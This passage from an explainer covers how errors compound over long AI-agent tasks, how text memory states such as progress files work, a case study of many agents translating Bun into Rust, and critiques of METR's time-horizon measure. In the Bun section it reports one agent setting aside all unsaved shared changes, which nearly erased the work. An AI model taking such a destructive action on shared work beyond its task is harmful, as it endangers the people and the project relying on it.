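Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason in writing, deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully remove it.

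Written reasoning made an even bigger difference when the researchers gave a model many words in a single turn. Without it, none of the models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3, could reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, could add over 100. The other models failed because they hadn't learned to add the numbers in parallel, not because of the theoretical limit. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, and the researchers note that a model could in principle add them in parallel.

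### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. This falls to s when

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, t is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
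| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to slow down on short tests while the length of the tasks that models can complete still grows exponentially. This is the illusion that the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper refers to.

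The researchers measured how many numbers several leading models of 2025 could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Reversing the formula gives the accuracy per number that would produce each result if errors were independent (last column).

| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied accuracy per number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
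| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The formula is too optimistic if accuracy falls during the task. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of a perfect run then drops below half at step 29 instead of step 69. Self-conditioning can't cause this loss, because the text contains no errors until the model makes its first one. It lowers accuracy afterwards, when the model has to recover.

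The formula can also be too pessimistic, because errors often cluster in certain tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent using GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, an agent would succeed in all six runs on only 1.6% of tasks. An agent may therefore be much more reliable on long tasks of a kind it can already do than its average accuracy suggests.

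Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose an agent that is on track makes an error with probability e at each step, and an agent that is off track gets back on track with probability r. After t steps, the chance that it is on track is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ᵗ

If an agent makes an error with probability e = 0.01 per step and never recovers, the chance that it is still on track after 69 steps is 50%. If it corrects errors with probability 0.2 per step, the chance is 95% and stays there however long the task lasts. If the probability of recovery is only 0.01 per step, as it might be for a model that imitates its own mistakes, the chance after 69 steps is 62%.

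Some errors are permanent, such as emptying a bin with the parcel still inside. If the robot immediately fixes nine errors out of ten and the tenth is permanent, it makes a permanent error on 0.1% of steps and has an even chance of lasting 693 steps without one. The results from Sinha and colleagues don't include the benefit of fixing errors, because they counted a run as a success only if it contained no mistakes.

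### Memory states written in words

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If its context holds 200,000 tokens and each action and its result together take 500, the context is full after 400 actions. The agent then has to delete part of the history or replace it with something shorter.

A summary, a to-do list and a progress file are all memory states written in words. A list of 20 errands with the finished ones ticked is the same record that a reward machine would keep. Summaries also have to pass the Myhill–Nerode test. The summary "three errands done" passes if the errands have a fixed order, but it fails if the robot can do them in any order, because it doesn't show which ones are left.

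A designer who writes a reward machine knows the goal exactly, but the author of a summary, often the model itself, must predict what will matter later. An agent fixing a program may need an error message from its 20th action when it reaches its 300th. It can look the message up if it has saved the full log in a file and something in the summary prompts it to look.

An explicit record can help an agent if it is correct and hurt if it contains errors. Donnelly and colleagues' agent, which wasn't a language model, couldn't reliably learn a sequence of four letters until it could see a record of its progress, which was always correct. The models that didn't reason in writing did better when Sinha and colleagues deleted the models' earlier turns, which contained errors. A progress file that wrongly lists the post as collected could be worse than no file, because the robot would never go back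 for it.

### How one large project kept its records

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used many AI agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the original had 535,496 lines and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate it. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral judge of the model.

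The Zig code was in 1,448 files. If each file is either translated or not, there are 2¹⁴⁴⁸ possible stages of progress, a number with 436 digits. No agent had to handle all those stages, because a list of 1,448 items is enough to record which one the work has reached. Sumner describes most of the work as a loop: take the next task from a list, do it, have two other agents review the result, and apply their corrections. An agent translating one file doesn't need to know what happened with the others.

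The agents did need to make consistent choices, so two files recorded decisions instead of progress. One, PORTING.md, came from about three hours of discussion between Sumner and Claude about how to express Zig patterns in Rust. The other, LIFETIMES.tsv, listed how long the program must keep each piece of data in memory, which Rust requires programmers to specify. An agent that had not seen the discussion could read both files and follow the same rules. Sumner tried the process on three source files before applying it to all the source files.

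Shared records can also fail in ways that private ones can't. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside all the unsaved changes in the shared folder, another brought them back, and the work was soon in danger of being erased. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and later split the work across four separate copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

When the agents finished the first translation, none of it worked. They then fixed the errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns the code into something a computer can run, and after that the failures in Bun's test suite. The tests make about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so the agents could run them on the Rust version without changing them. The agents had much less need to remember the past because any of them could find out what was still broken by running the tests on the current code,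 just as the coffee robot could read open orders from a whiteboard. "The new program passes every test" is a goal about the present state, even though reaching it took 11 days.

Tests catch only the mistakes they check for. Sumner shows several bugs that the compiler accepted but reviewers caught, including one where the program would have freed the same memory twice. Each reviewer saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Withholding the reasoning, like deleting earlier turns, keeps one agent's mistaken reasoning out of another's context.

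Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had run on the translated program since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a version number for Bun newer than any public release. We can't tell from a single project how much the lists, the two files and the tests each contributed.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about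 2 hours and 17 minutes.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

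If errors were independent and permanent, each doubling in the length of task an agent can complete would mean that it had halved its error rate per step. Agents that learn to notice and correct their errors could achieve the same doubling with a smaller reduction in that rate.

Agents are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

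The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

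Tasks that take humans longer also aren't always harder for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

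Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation relied on a general index of AI capability, so the gap is not evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

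### Long work and long memory

Human working time measures a task's difficulty, and a difficult task doesn't necessarily need much memory. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. An agent that solves them in turn needs to remember only which problem comes next. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems "that only make sense if you know what you already tried".

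The translation of Bun falls between the two. Agents could translate the files mostly in parallel, but the results had to work together, and an early decision about one file could cause an error in another. The translation therefore doesn't count as a one-year task in METR's sense just because it represents a year of human work.

A short task can also need a lot of memory. For example, an agent's goal might be to stop when a panel of lamps repeats a pattern. With 20 lamps and a new random pattern every second, a repeat would usually come within about 20 minutes, but by then the agent would have to remember more than 1,000 different patterns. A ten-line program could easily keep track of them, so a language model that can write and run one doesn't have to keep the patterns in its context.
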